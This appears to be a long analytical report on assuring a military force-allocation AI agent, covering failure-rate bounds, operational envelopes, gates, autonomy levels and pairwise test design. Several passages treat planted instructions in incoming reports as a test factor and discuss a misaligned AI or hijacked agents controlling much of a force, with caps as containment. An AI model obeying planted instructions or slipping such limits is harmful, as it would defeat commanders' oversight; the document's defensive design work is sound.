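Testers can lower the bound more, with far fewer extra trials, by testing whether the system detects departures than by running more clean cycles. By the trial-count formula, halving *h* from 0.0001 to 0.00005 would raise the number of clean cycles needed from 29,956 to about 60,000 and lower the bound by 4 per cent. Showing that the system misses no more than 1 departure in 100, rather than 1 in 20, would raise the number of clean detections needed from 59 to 299 and lower the bound by 61 per cent. Testers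 can stage departures, rather than wait for them, by feeding the agent old data or moving an attack forward. The staged departures must resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when an enemy chooses the real ones.

Tightening the envelope can raise the bound. In the last row, stricter limits halve the harm inside the envelope but double the number of cycles that fall outside it, and the bound nearly doubles. This might happen if a headquarters whose feeds often lag by twenty minutes set a ten-minute limit on their age. If the limits exclude ordinary working conditions, the agent will spend much of its time in fallback.

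The bound is too pessimistic in the common case where a system works to a stricter limit than it needs. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h with gusts up to 20, but treats 12 km/h as its limit to allow for imperfect sensing. If the drone fails to notice a wind of 13 km/h, it is past its working limit but still in conditions it can handle. A margin like this lowers the chance of missing the real boundary but causes more interruptions. Engineers should then calculate *e* and *m* for the real boundary and count the additional interruptions separately, including any harm from the handovers.

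The value of *e* also depends on the enemy. If jamming makes every feed stale, every cycle becomes a departure, *e* rises to 1 and the bound rises to about 0.06, or one cycle in 17. A low departure rate in a peacetime exercise is weak evidence of the rate under jamming. The detection and fallback figures then matter far more than anything the testers learned about the agent's ordinary work.

If testers insert four limits, each with 95 per cent confidence, they can safely claim only 80 per cent confidence in the result, because each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. To restore 95 per cent overall, with the allowance for error split equally among the limits, they need about 46 per cent more clean trials for each quantity they estimate in this way.

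The bound can be used only if the envelope fits the role and the evidence still applies, but it has no term for either condition. If the envelope omits a unit's current task, testers may measure *h* on a mix of moves that leaves out the dangerous ones. If the agent has gathered a month of notes since the tests, all four numbers describe an earlier version of it.

### What a smaller envelope saves

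Limiting an agent to a smaller domain does not by itself reduce the number of trials needed, because that number depends only on the target failure rate and the required confidence. Showing that an agent fails no more than once in 10,000 cycles takes 29,956 clean trials whether it serves one depot or a whole theatre. Narrowing the domain reduces the count directly only when testers want to show the rate separately for each kind of situation. Ten kinds would then need 299,560 trials, and narrowing to three would reduce the total to 89,868.

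When the claim is about an average rate, limiting it to an envelope makes the test sample more credible, because testers can measure their coverage against declared combinations of, say, feed age, road state and unit type. The envelope can also exclude rare moments that an average conceals, such as the one cycle in 1,000 when a unit is screening an imminent attack. The system must then recognise those moments reliably, so part of the test effort saved goes into testing detection.

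Narrowing the claim also lets engineers replace some statistical evidence with enforcement. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) analyses systems in which either of two components can bring about a safe state. One is complex, and engineers can only estimate how often it fails. The other is simple and has been analysed so thoroughly that engineers can plausibly claim it has no faults. The allocation agent and its gate have roughly this form, since the agent can refrain from ordering a forbidden move and the gate can block the order if the agent gives it.

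As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, restate, engineers cannot just multiply the two components' failure rates, because the failures may not be independent. Whether the simple component contains a fault, however, is a fact about that component and does not change from one situation to the next. The whole system can fail only if the complex component fails and the simple one is faulty. Given both probabilities, the chance of system failure is therefore at most

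(chance that the complex component fails) × (chance that the simple component is not perfect)

Suppose the headquarters can tolerate a forbidden move in 1 cycle in 10,000. Without a gate, testers need 29,956 clean cycles to support that figure. If engineers can justify a 99 per cent probability that the gate has no fault, the agent may attempt a forbidden move in 1 cycle in 100, and 299 clean cycles are enough to support that. The remaining factor of 100 has to come from proving the gate. This example ignores the possibility that an engineer's uncertainty about one component may be linked to uncertainty about the other. Littlewood and Rushby's conservative bound allows for this, under assumptions they consider plausible, and uses estimates of three quantities.

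The argument applies better to the gate's code, which may well be perfect, than to the list that the code consults. A late report that leaves the list out of date may also mislead the agent into proposing the move. Both safeguards would then fail for the same reason, which is the dependence that the product of two probabilities was supposed to avoid. To use the bound, engineers would need to include the upkeep of the list in what they prove about the gate, or accept a much weaker figure. They also need to consider the opposite fault, where the gate blocks an order that the force needs. Littlewood and Rushby extend their analysis to such faults in monitored systems of a type that engineers have proposed for aircraft.

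Finally, narrowing can limit the consequences of a mistake. If the gate confines the agent to maintenance units, most of its remaining errors send a repair company to the wrong place for a day. A commander might tolerate one such error in 100 cycles, or about one every four days, and 299 clean trials would again support the claim. At ten minutes per simulated cycle, one copy of the agent could finish them in just over two days. The same commander would be reckless to accept that error rate for screening units, so this few trials are enough only because the gate prevents the serious mistakes.

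### Accrediting one use at a time

These savings support approving an agent for particular jobs. A former Chief AI Officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency for intelligence from imagery and maps, argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the Pentagon should accredit models for specific uses instead of giving them blanket approval as safe for government. The article also recommends scoring their accuracy statistically against the conditions of each mission. A general model might coordinate the work, but specialised agents or ordinary software functions, each tested and accredited for its task, should carry it out. The article proposes DoD Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapon systems, as the benchmark. The directive requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.

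This opinion piece reports no trial, but its main proposal fits the arithmetic well. Assigning the work to functions that can do only one thing is close to assigning it to a gate that engineers can analyse. The article also claims that the most accurate AI is the safest, which is much weaker. An agent that errs only when a unit is screening an imminent attack, in one cycle out of 1,000, would score 99.9 per cent. Accuracy scores also concern behaviour inside the envelope, which accounts for only 8 per cent of the bound in the worked example.

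The main objection is that an organisation can collect narrow approvals and still miss the danger. Richard and colleagues warn that test evidence can satisfy a process without justifying conclusions about the system in the field. Safety cases have failed this way before. Habli and colleagues cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, after which a review highlighted how a safety case can degenerate into a paper exercise. They also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them largely because the approach looks sensible. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, which is some reassurance, although practitioners have a stake in the answer.

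A safety case is supposed to guard against empty process because it must argue for an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. Narrow claims weaken this protection because whoever writes the envelope also chooses which outcome to examine. Suppose a headquarters accredits an agent to summarise intelligence reports and tests whether each summary is accurate. The agent could pass every test and still mislead the commander by leaving out a crucial report. Its role would be more accurately described as "deciding what the commander reads", which would need different tests.

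Separate approvals can also miss harm that arises between uses. One agent might move repair companies to the front while another routes ammunition convoys, and together they could block the only usable road even though both stay inside their envelopes. The risks add up even when the agents never interfere with each other. If a headquarters accredits 20 uses, each with an hourly cycle and a bound of 0.00129, the combined limit is one harmful event about every 39 hours. The file for each use would list a risk of about one event a month, which a commander might have accepted for that use alone.

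Accrediting one use at a time is better than a blanket approval, which would not solve this problem because it would need a sample of situations that nobody can draw. This holds only if each approval covers departures from the envelope as well as ordinary work, and if some authority adds up the bounds across uses and can refuse another use.

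## How an envelope is specified

A written envelope has to describe both the conditions in which an agent may work and what it may do in them. Driving, aviation and shipping have standards or draft rules for describing the conditions, but these only partly suit a headquarters. There are several proposals for describing the agent's conduct but no settled standard, so anyone writing an envelope for the allocation agent has to combine pieces from different fields.

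### Operating conditions for cars

In the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels, an operational design domain (ODD) includes conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A level 4 car drives itself only within its ODD. A level 5 car has no such limit, so only its maker would have to support a system-wide claim.

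To write an ODD, an author works through a list of attributes and states which values of each the function can handle. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides such a list with three branches: scenery, such as junctions and lanes; environmental conditions, such as rain and fog; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic.

The author also has to decide how to treat anything the list omits. A restrictive ODD includes only the listed conditions, while a permissive one includes everything except the listed exclusions. The choice matters most for things nobody considered. If the allocation agent may move "ten named maintenance companies", a field hospital is outside its envelope even if the author never thought about hospitals. If it may move "any unit that is not screening", the hospital is inside the envelope.

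These standards mostly use ordinary language, which test software cannot check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents a restrictive ODD, based on ISO 34503, in Pkl, a machine-readable configuration language that Apple developed. The template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default value. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. The side of the road that traffic drives on has no default, so anyone writing an ODD from the template must choose one. When given a speed limit of 31 where the template allowed at most 30, the software rejected the file and identified the line at fault.

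Leaving out defaults would be useful in a headquarters. If the template had no default for the time of the next attack, nobody could issue an envelope with that field blank. But the software only compares a file with a template, so it would accept a six-hour limit where the force needed twelve, and it would not detect that an attack was now four hours away. Skoglund and colleagues call their result an initial proof of concept and leave checks during operation to future work. They also note that their files do not refer back to the taxonomy and that the language keeps no version history.

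### Conditions derived from data

Experts can usually give a range for each attribute, but they find it much harder to say which combinations are acceptable. For example, an aircraft's safe landing speed depends on the weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2026) therefore derives an ODD from recorded conditions.

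Their method treats each recorded condition *x*ᵢ as an anchor. Around it they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ(*x*), which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions as

α(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(*x*))

A new condition is inside the ODD if α(*x*) reaches a chosen threshold. If only two anchors are close enough to affect α, and they contribute 0.6 and 0.5, then α is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The engineers set the threshold using held-back records, based on the share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude.

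The simpler alternative is a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data, but it also encloses gaps that contain no data. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from some aviation data and then tested each method on points from that region. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of them. Their own method accepted 4.2 per cent, which fell to 0.55 per cent when they supplied examples from the region as conditions to exclude.

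They also applied the method to two parts of a collision-avoidance system for airliners, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. Over 99 per cent of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the known ODD. However, with the threshold set to exclude about a tenth of valid records, the method accepted only 59 per cent of valid test conditions for the vertical part and 46 per cent for the horizontal. The recorded conditions had not covered large parts of the real ODD.

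This weakness would be serious for a headquarters, because an envelope derived from a year of peacetime logs would exclude most wartime conditions. It would also include bad habits. If the staff often worked from three-hour-old feeds, the envelope would include feeds that old. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method keeps unsafe conditions that appear in the data and omits valid ones that do not. They regard a derived ODD as one piece of evidence within a larger safety case, to be used alongside expert judgement. The method also requires measured quantities, so it cannot cover a unit's task.

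### Limits for aircraft, ships and weapons

According to Christensen and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition of an ODD and applies it to any AI-based system. In shipping, drafts of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships refer to an "operational envelope" and require a fallback for when a ship cannot stay inside it. In 2025 the organisation planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one in force from 2032.

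For US weapons, the comparable limits are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires testing to confirm that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with its commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive gives no figures for the time or area, so somebody has to set them for each weapon and mission. Because the department can reissue the directive, an envelope that relies on it should cite a particular version.

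An agent that moves repair companies probably falls outside the directive, which concerns weapons that select or engage targets. The directive's approach is still useful for such an agent because it limits how long and how far a machine may continue on one human decision, and states what must happen at that limit.

### Why a headquarters resists such a list

In command, as Richard and colleagues warned, an enemy contests the conditions. Fog forms regardless of how well a car handles it, but an enemy who learns that the allocation agent stops when its feeds are an hour old has a reason to delay them by more than an hour. An enemy who has fed the agent false reports wants it to keep working, and will make sure that the feeds arrive on time. An enemy therefore has a reason to steal the written limits, and a limit on the age of reports does not protect against false reports that are recent.

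The participants also change. Richard and colleagues describe a coalition in which one nation connects its own decision-support system to a shared one. The integration is technically routine, but the new system brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority, so the approved list of connected systems is immediately out of date. A similar change can occur inside one army. In their force-allocation scenario, the agent starts making recommendations about new units as soon as they come under the command, although no one decided that it should.

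Finally, many of the conditions that matter are set by people, unlike rainfall, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. A company is "in reserve" because a commander has said so, perhaps over the radio ten minutes ago. An envelope can refer to such conditions only through a record that people maintain.

A list of conditions is still useful. For example, a limit on the age of a feed protects against ordinary delays, which are common. But the list cannot support as much of the safety argument as it does for a car, so more of that argument has to rest on limits to the agent's own actions.

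### Permissions, scope, rules and autonomy

For those actions, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an operational envelope with five parts. They wrote it for regulated businesses and used it to generate test scenarios. Their main example is an agent that looks for money laundering, shown here beside a version for the allocation agent:

| Part | Compliance analyst | Allocation agent |
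|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions (Π) | Flag suspicious activity, file reports, escalate, but not approve loans or make trades | Read feeds, propose reassignments, order moves of maintenance companies |
| Domain scope (Σ) | Money laundering, customer identity, sanctions | Readiness, logistics, support areas |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Never tell customers that the bank has reported them | Never leave a support area without a maintenance company |
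| Governance rules (Γ) | Named US banking regulations and guidance | The operation order and standing orders in force |
| Autonomy level (Λ) | L2 | L2 for maintenance moves, L0 for everything else |

The autonomy levels run from L0 to L3. At L0 the agent suggests actions and a person approves each one. At L1 a person approves the agent's plan. At L2 the agent acts within its limits and escalates when its confidence is low. At L3 it acts on its own throughout the envelope and reports afterwards. Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level. They call this a design requirement because it does not follow from the definition.

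They also give a test for whether a trajectory stays inside the envelope. Write *s*ᵢ for the state at step *i* and *a*ᵢ for the action the agent takes there. The trajectory complies if, at every step,

- *a*ᵢ is in Π;
- the domains involved in *s*ᵢ are all in Σ;
- *s*ᵢ satisfies every safety property in Φ;
- *s*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ together satisfy every governance rule in Γ.

The compliance condition does not include the autonomy level, Λ. Suppose a commander sets the allocation agent to L0 for its first week, and it orders a maintenance move without waiting for approval. The move is a permitted action in a permitted domain and breaks no safety property, so the trajectory complies unless Γ contains a separate rule that each order needs a recorded approval. Whoever writes the envelope has to include that rule, because otherwise the autonomy level does not affect whether the trajectory complies.

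The test also applies to one step at a time. One of Tuan and Sanyal's safety properties is that the agent must verify a customer's identity before opening an account's records. A state can show whether that happened only if it includes a record of earlier steps. Suppose a support area holds three maintenance companies and the allocation agent orders all three away within a few minutes. If the check reads a database that has not yet registered any of the moves, each order appears to leave two companies behind, so all three orders pass and the area is left empty. The state therefore has to include orders already given.

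Tuan and Sanyal derive the five parts automatically from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts and regulations. Richard and colleagues suggest adapting this approach to command. The approach should work best where authority is already written down, as in a bank that records what each role may approve. In a headquarters, some authority is given only in spoken orders, which someone would have to write down before a program could derive anything from them.

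Even a well-defined permission can fail because of a detail in the data. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that they ran alongside a Vietnamese bank's normal process without letting the agent act. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a conversion rule had removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A list of maintenance companies could fail in the same way if one system wrote "3 Maint Coy" and another "3rd Maintenance Company". An envelope should therefore identify units by a unique code.

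### Acting, asking and stopping

An envelope must also specify what an agent does near the edge of its permissions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as a region of actions that an institution has authorised in advance. The agent acts inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either escalates to someone with authority or does nothing. An action is inside only if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted method, and lies within the agent's authority.

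Their example is an agent that rebooks a business trip. It may hold a new fare if the flight is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and the extra cost is at most 200. Its flight data must be less than 15 minutes old. It must not alter an international trip without approval. Much of this would suit the allocation agent if the travel terms were replaced. The condition on evidence is a useful addition to Tuan and Sanyal's five parts, which have no separate place for the age or source of information.

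Armesto and Kolb say that the agent should ask about an increase close to the cap, but in their formal version of the example it acts at 200 or below and escalates above 200, which leaves no increase for it to ask about. If the envelope's author wants the agent to ask, the envelope has to define a band in which it does. For example, the allocation agent might act alone while its feeds are less than 45 minutes old, ask between 45 and 60, and stop at 60.

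The proposal also includes a version for cases where nobody can be sure that the four conditions hold. The agent acts if the probability that all four hold is above a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. This is sensible in principle but strict in practice. If the conditions are independent and each is 97 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all four do is about 89 per cent, so a 90 per cent threshold would already stop the agent. The harder problem is who estimates these probabilities. If the agent does, the limit on the agent depends on its own judgement. For serious actions, a fixed rule that an officer can read is probably better.

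Permitting each step in a sequence does not permit the whole sequence. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an employee who may draft and approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. They add a separate condition on the whole sequence, which can cover the order of steps, accumulated risk and separation of duties. Such a condition would deal with the case of the three companies that leave one support area. However, their paper is a conceptual framework, and they have not tested whether people can write these conditions completely enough to rely on.

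An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point similarly proposes that the stakes of each action determine a weapon system's authority. An action that could do irreversible harm, such as an attack near protected civilian infrastructure, would need a person's explicit approval. The operator would see four possible outcomes: the machine acts, hands over to a person, holds or aborts. Setting authority by action suits the allocation agent better than setting a single autonomy level for the whole system, because the agent's two kinds of move have very different consequences.

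When the agent may act without asking, whoever wrote the limit has in effect made the decision. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes this shift at level 4 of its proposed scale of military autonomy, where a system selects and carries out actions within defined mission sets and people exercise authority earlier, through design and authorisation. It also associates this level with responsibility spread thinly across the system's life. An envelope for such a system should therefore include the name of the person who approved it.

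### What the system must not do

Most requirements describe what a system must do. In *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that this is not enough when engineers cannot fully predict a system's behaviour. They call for "negative requirements", which state what a system must not do under any conditions. For an unmanned undersea vehicle, these might rule out certain types of target, manoeuvres near sensitive infrastructure, or unauthorised entry into a region.

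The thesis reports that safety analyses often imply limits on what an AI system may do, but that acquisition programmes rarely record them as formal requirements. It proposes that engineers derive each limit from a hazard or policy, link it to a test, and enforce it with a component separate from the AI. A practical advantage is that the limits would stay fixed when developers retrained the model, and each new version would have to pass the same tests. The thesis is conceptual, however, and applies the proposal only to a representative programme on paper.

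The undersea setting also shows a limit of having a system ask its operator at the envelope's boundary. A submerged vehicle may have no contact with its operator for long periods, so telling it to ask amounts to telling it to wait. A headquarters can also lose contact with a watch officer, if only because the officer is busy, so the envelope has to state what happens when nobody answers.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why a description of the task cannot replace such limits. Safety engineers look for harm that a system can do even while it meets its specification. For example, a car's specification may require it to get into the correct lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner harder than 2 metres per second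 squared. A car that cuts in sharply can reach the correct lane and still violate the safety requirement.

Khlaaf also proposed an ODD for general AI systems, when GPT-3 was still a leading example. It has five categories: the application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data and money. She argued that assessors should examine each intended use separately, much as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

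Her categories help an author look for hazards, but they do not define when an agent should stop. The category for people is the most useful one here because it covers what a human in the loop is there to do. The roles it lists include correcting errors, taking responsibility, slowing the process down, and serving merely as a "warm body". If the watch officer is supposed to catch bad moves, the envelope must give the officer enough time and information to do so. Calling the arrangement a safeguard is misleading if the officer is there mainly to take the blame.

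Negative requirements are not enough on their own either, since an agent that does nothing meets all of them. They also work only for acts that a machine can recognise. "Do not order a move for any unit outside this list" is easy to check, but "do not endanger the force" is not, because it does not specify which acts endanger the force.

### How much of a force one agent may direct

None of these proposals necessarily limits the scale of what an agent does. An agent could make fifty individually permitted moves and immobilise every repair company in the theatre at once.

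Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, treats scale itself as a danger. In a human army, a corrupt or mistaken order has to pass through many people who may question, delay or refuse it. As machines that always obey replace those people, fewer nodes control more of the force, so a hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI system would need to take over only a few. Torges proposes containment, a remedy borrowed from nuclear command that limits how much of the force any one node can reach and avoids a weakness that all the nodes share.

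He expects commanders to accept containment more readily than safeguards that restrict their own orders, because containment protects their control. However, a force divided among several systems may act more slowly and less coherently than one that a single system can coordinate. The argument concerns forces far more automated than any today, but a cap is easy to apply to an allocation agent. If the agent may have only three of ten maintenance companies on the road at once, no error, credential theft or planted instruction can put more than 30 per cent of them in transit through that agent.

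A cap on each agent gives less protection if several agents share a flaw. Four agents that each control ten companies and can have three on the road at once could together put twelve on the road. If they all run on the same model, one planted sentence might affect all four, so the cap has to apply to the group as well. It also has to limit movement over a period of time as well as at any one moment, or an agent could still move all ten of its companies within a day or two.

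### The allocation agent's envelope in full

The example below combines these pieces. All the numbers are invented, and a real headquarters would need to justify each one.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role | Match repair capacity to need by moving ten named maintenance companies between four rear support areas. Propose reassignments of other units. Give no advice on targets. |
| Conditions | Every logistics feed is less than 60 minutes old. No attack by the force is due within six hours, and the operations staff have confirmed its timing within the past hour. |
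| Sources | The readiness database, the logistics feeds, the current plan, and a register in which the operations staff record each unit's task. Text in a report is information, never an instruction. |
| Tools | Functions that read these sources, send a proposal to the watch officer or order a move. The movement function accepts only the codes of the ten companies and four areas. The agent cannot add tools or start other agents. |
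| Forbidden actions | Moving a company whose recorded task is anything other than maintenance. Leaving a support area without a company, counting moves already ordered. Changing the plan or the task register. |
| Authority | Order permitted moves alone, with at most three companies on the road at once and six moves in 24 hours. Ask the watch officer first if a feed is more than 45 minutes old or an attack is due within eight hours. Hold if no answer comes within 15 minutes. |
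| Memory | Keep notes for one watch. Record the source and time of each note, and label the agent's own inferences. The relieving officer decides which notes to keep. |
| Expiry | 30 days after approval, or sooner if anyone changes the model, tools, sources, list of companies or chain of command. The chief of operations signs the envelope and each renewal. |

The entry on conditions requires the staff to confirm the timing of the attack every hour, which limits how long the agent can act on an outdated plan. Suppose the plan puts an attack at 11:00 and the staff confirm this at 01:30. At 01:40 they bring the attack forward to 07:00, but nobody updates the plan. When the agent reviews the force at 02:00, it still calculates that the attack is nine hours away and may order a move that it should not. But the confirmation lapses at 02:30, so the agent stops before its next review at 03:00. Without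 the need for confirmation, it could have gone on making or proposing moves until 05:00, when the attack would be six hours away under the old plan but only two in reality. However, somebody has to confirm the timing 24 times a day, and a tired officer may start doing so without checking.

The task register covers the case of the maintenance company that a commander sends to screen. The company's code is still on the list, but its recorded task has changed, so the agent may not move it. This works only if the operations staff record the change promptly. The envelope therefore moves part of the burden from the AI model to a clerk's routine, which is easier to inspect but tends to break down in a crisis.

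The entry on memory addresses a problem that Richard and colleagues describe. When an agent passes its notes from one watch to the next, the relieving officer may be unable to tell what someone observed from what the agent inferred. "Area 3 is short of spare parts" might be a report from Area 3 or the agent's guess based on a late delivery. Labeling each note as observed or inferred helps if the agent applies the labels correctly, which testers would have to check.

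Some entries are much easier to enforce than others. Ordinary software can restrict the movement function to ten codes. No equally simple mechanism makes a model treat the text of a report only as information, so for now that entry is closer to an aim than an enforceable limit. It still belongs in the envelope because testers can use it to decide what to attack. A reviewer should mark which entries depend on software, which on staff and which on the model's own behaviour.

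### "Protect the main effort"

The commander would probably give an instruction like "keep repair capacity where we need it, and protect the main effort". The table covers the first half tolerably well. For the second half, it has only rules that should usually have the same effect.

A rule that forbids the agent to move any unit whose task is to screen does not cover units that protect the main effort but are not labelled as screening. An engineer company holding a bridge may be the only thing that keeps the enemy off the main effort's flank. A maintenance company in a rear area may be repairing the screen's vehicles, and moving it could halve the screen by the next morning. The envelope as written permits this second move, since the company's recorded task is maintenance and no other rule forbids it.

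A geographic rule seems closer to what the commander means. It might require at least one combat-ready unit within five kilometres of the main effort, on the side facing the enemy. The agent would need to know where the enemy is to apply this rule, which is often what the screen is there to find out. A unit could also meet the requirement while out of fuel, or fail it while protecting the main effort well from a hill six kilometres away.

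The envelope could instead limit the probability that the enemy surprises the main effort. This is perhaps closest to the commander's purpose, but nobody in the headquarters can calculate that probability reliably. If the agent estimated it, the rule would depend on an unvalidated model of the battle.

The meaning of the instruction also changes as the battle develops. A commander may make a different brigade the main effort, or leave a flank exposed for two hours to gain speed. Moving the screen would then be correct. Richard and colleagues point out that a change of priorities based on new intelligence can look exactly like one based on a misreading of the commander's intent. An observer who saw only the order to move the screen could not tell which had happened. They also note that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than any property engineers could prove, and recommend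 applying formal methods to the limits of the envelope instead.

The rules in the table follow that advice. They leave the judgement about the main effort to the commander and prevent the agent from making the moves most likely to interfere with it. They will sometimes block a useful move or allow a harmful one, such as moving the company that repairs the screen's vehicles. The author could add a rule for that company, but only if someone anticipates the case. No list of such rules will be equivalent to the commander's instruction, so the person who signs the envelope has to accept the difference as part of the residual uncertainty.

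## Testing inside a declared envelope

A declared envelope defines which situations count, so testers can measure what share of them they have tried. Without one, they could run 480 scenarios and still not know their coverage. To measure it, testers turn the declared conditions into factors, combine the factors into scenarios, and choose which scenarios to run and how often. They then need an oracle to judge each run, and a statement of what they covered.

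### From declared conditions to factors

The allocation agent's envelope could yield five factors with four levels each:

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Age of the oldest logistics feed | Under 15 minutes | 15–30 minutes | 30–45 minutes | 45–60 minutes |
| B. Time until the next attack | Over 24 hours | 12–24 hours | 8–12 hours | 6–8 hours |
| C. Companies already on the road | None | One | Two | Three |
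| D. Area with the worst shortage of repair capacity | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
| E. Incoming reports | Consistent | One missing | Two contradictory | One with a planted instruction |

All these conditions lie inside the envelope, but they don't all require the same behaviour. At A4 or B4 the agent must ask the watch officer before it orders a move, and at C4 it may not order one at all. The boundaries between levels therefore fall where the agent's permissions change. Testers should also add a few runs just below and just above each limit, for example with feeds aged 44 and 46 minutes.

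Somebody still has to turn each combination of levels into a scenario by writing the reports, placing the units and deciding what the plan contains. Two people could build very different tests from the same combination.

The five factors also leave out the officer who reads the agent's proposals. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) offers a way to find such omissions at the design stage. It represents the person and the machine as two linked loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, analysts ask whether the machine's output is acceptable, whether its errors follow a pattern, and how much the output changes when the input repeats or shifts slightly. They also ask whether the machine reports its confidence, whether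 it still works near the edge of its design domain, and whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

The study's abstract describes an AI assistant for command and control, but its worked example is an invented air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. A controller who can't understand a recommendation in time may start to ignore the system, or may follow it without understanding. Larwood and colleagues say this failure could come from data at the edge of the operating envelope or from a sequence that keeps changing in response to small changes in its input. They tested no system, so the study helps testers decide what to look for but doesn't show how often the failure happens. Their questions would suggest at least two more factors for the allocation agent, the watch officer's workload and how often the agent revises its proposals.

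They also describe validating an operational design domain as an open research question. So testers can measure coverage of the five factors exactly, but they have no established way to show that these five are the right ones.

### Sixteen tests for 1,024 combinations

Five factors with four levels each have 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testing every pair of levels from different factors at least once, such as a 50-minute feed with a planted instruction, requires fewer tests. The five factors form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, for a total of 160. Each test sets all five factors, so it covers ten of the 160. Covering them all takes at least 16 tests, and 16 are enough only if no pair of levels repeats.

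Such a design exists. It is an orthogonal array, which Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, define as a table in which any *t* columns contain every combination of levels equally often. The number *t* is the array's strength, and covering pairs requires a strength of two. A separate collection of ready-made designs, also called *Orthogonal Arrays* and computed by Art Owen, includes one with five factors, four levels and 16 runs. In the version below, each cell is one test and gives the levels of C, D and E in that order:

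| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| **A2** | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| **A3** | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| **A4** | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

The construction numbers the levels of each factor from 0 to 3. If *a* and *b* are the levels of the first two factors, the other three columns are *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b* and *a* + 3*b*. These sums use the arithmetic of a four-element field, in which every number except 0 has a multiplicative inverse. Using remainders after division by 4 would not work, because 2 × 2 would equal 0 and some pairs of levels would occur twice while others never occurred.

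The bottom right cell is the only test that combines old feeds with a near attack. In that test, no company is on the road, Area 3 has the worst shortage and one report is missing. If the agent stripped a support area bare only when the feeds were old, an attack was near and two companies were already on the road, all 16 tests would miss the fault, however many times the testers repeated them. The design covers all 160 pairs of levels but only 160 of the 640 triples, and covering every triple would take at least 64 tests.

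Some combinations may also be impossible. If the headquarters clears the roads before an attack, three companies will never be on the road when an attack is six to eight hours away, so nobody can run the test that combines A1 and B4. Deleting that test would also lose nine other pairs, including the only test of fresh feeds with contradictory reports. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) notes that testers often handle forbidden combinations by making ad hoc changes to a design that ignored them, and that finding the best design becomes computationally hard once some pairs are forbidden. With five factors, a computer can easily find an adequate replacement. Testers are more likely to err by deleting the test and still claiming to have covered every pair.

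A replacement design would probably repeat some pairs, making it a covering array, which is a set of tests that includes every pair at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate these arrays. Adding the officer's workload as a sixth factor would also require a covering array, because 16 tests cannot cover every pair if there is another four-level factor.

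Such a small set of tests is better for finding a failure than for identifying its cause. If the agent does worst in the four tests with the oldest feeds, the cause may be the age of the feeds or an interaction between the attack time and the number of companies on the road. Lin and Stufken call such effects aliased, meaning that the design can't separate them, so finding the cause takes further tests.

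### What 480 clean runs would show

If testers run each of the 16 scenarios 30 times and see no failure in the 480 runs, the failure rate by the trial-count formula is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/480), or about 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and both conditions are doubtful here.

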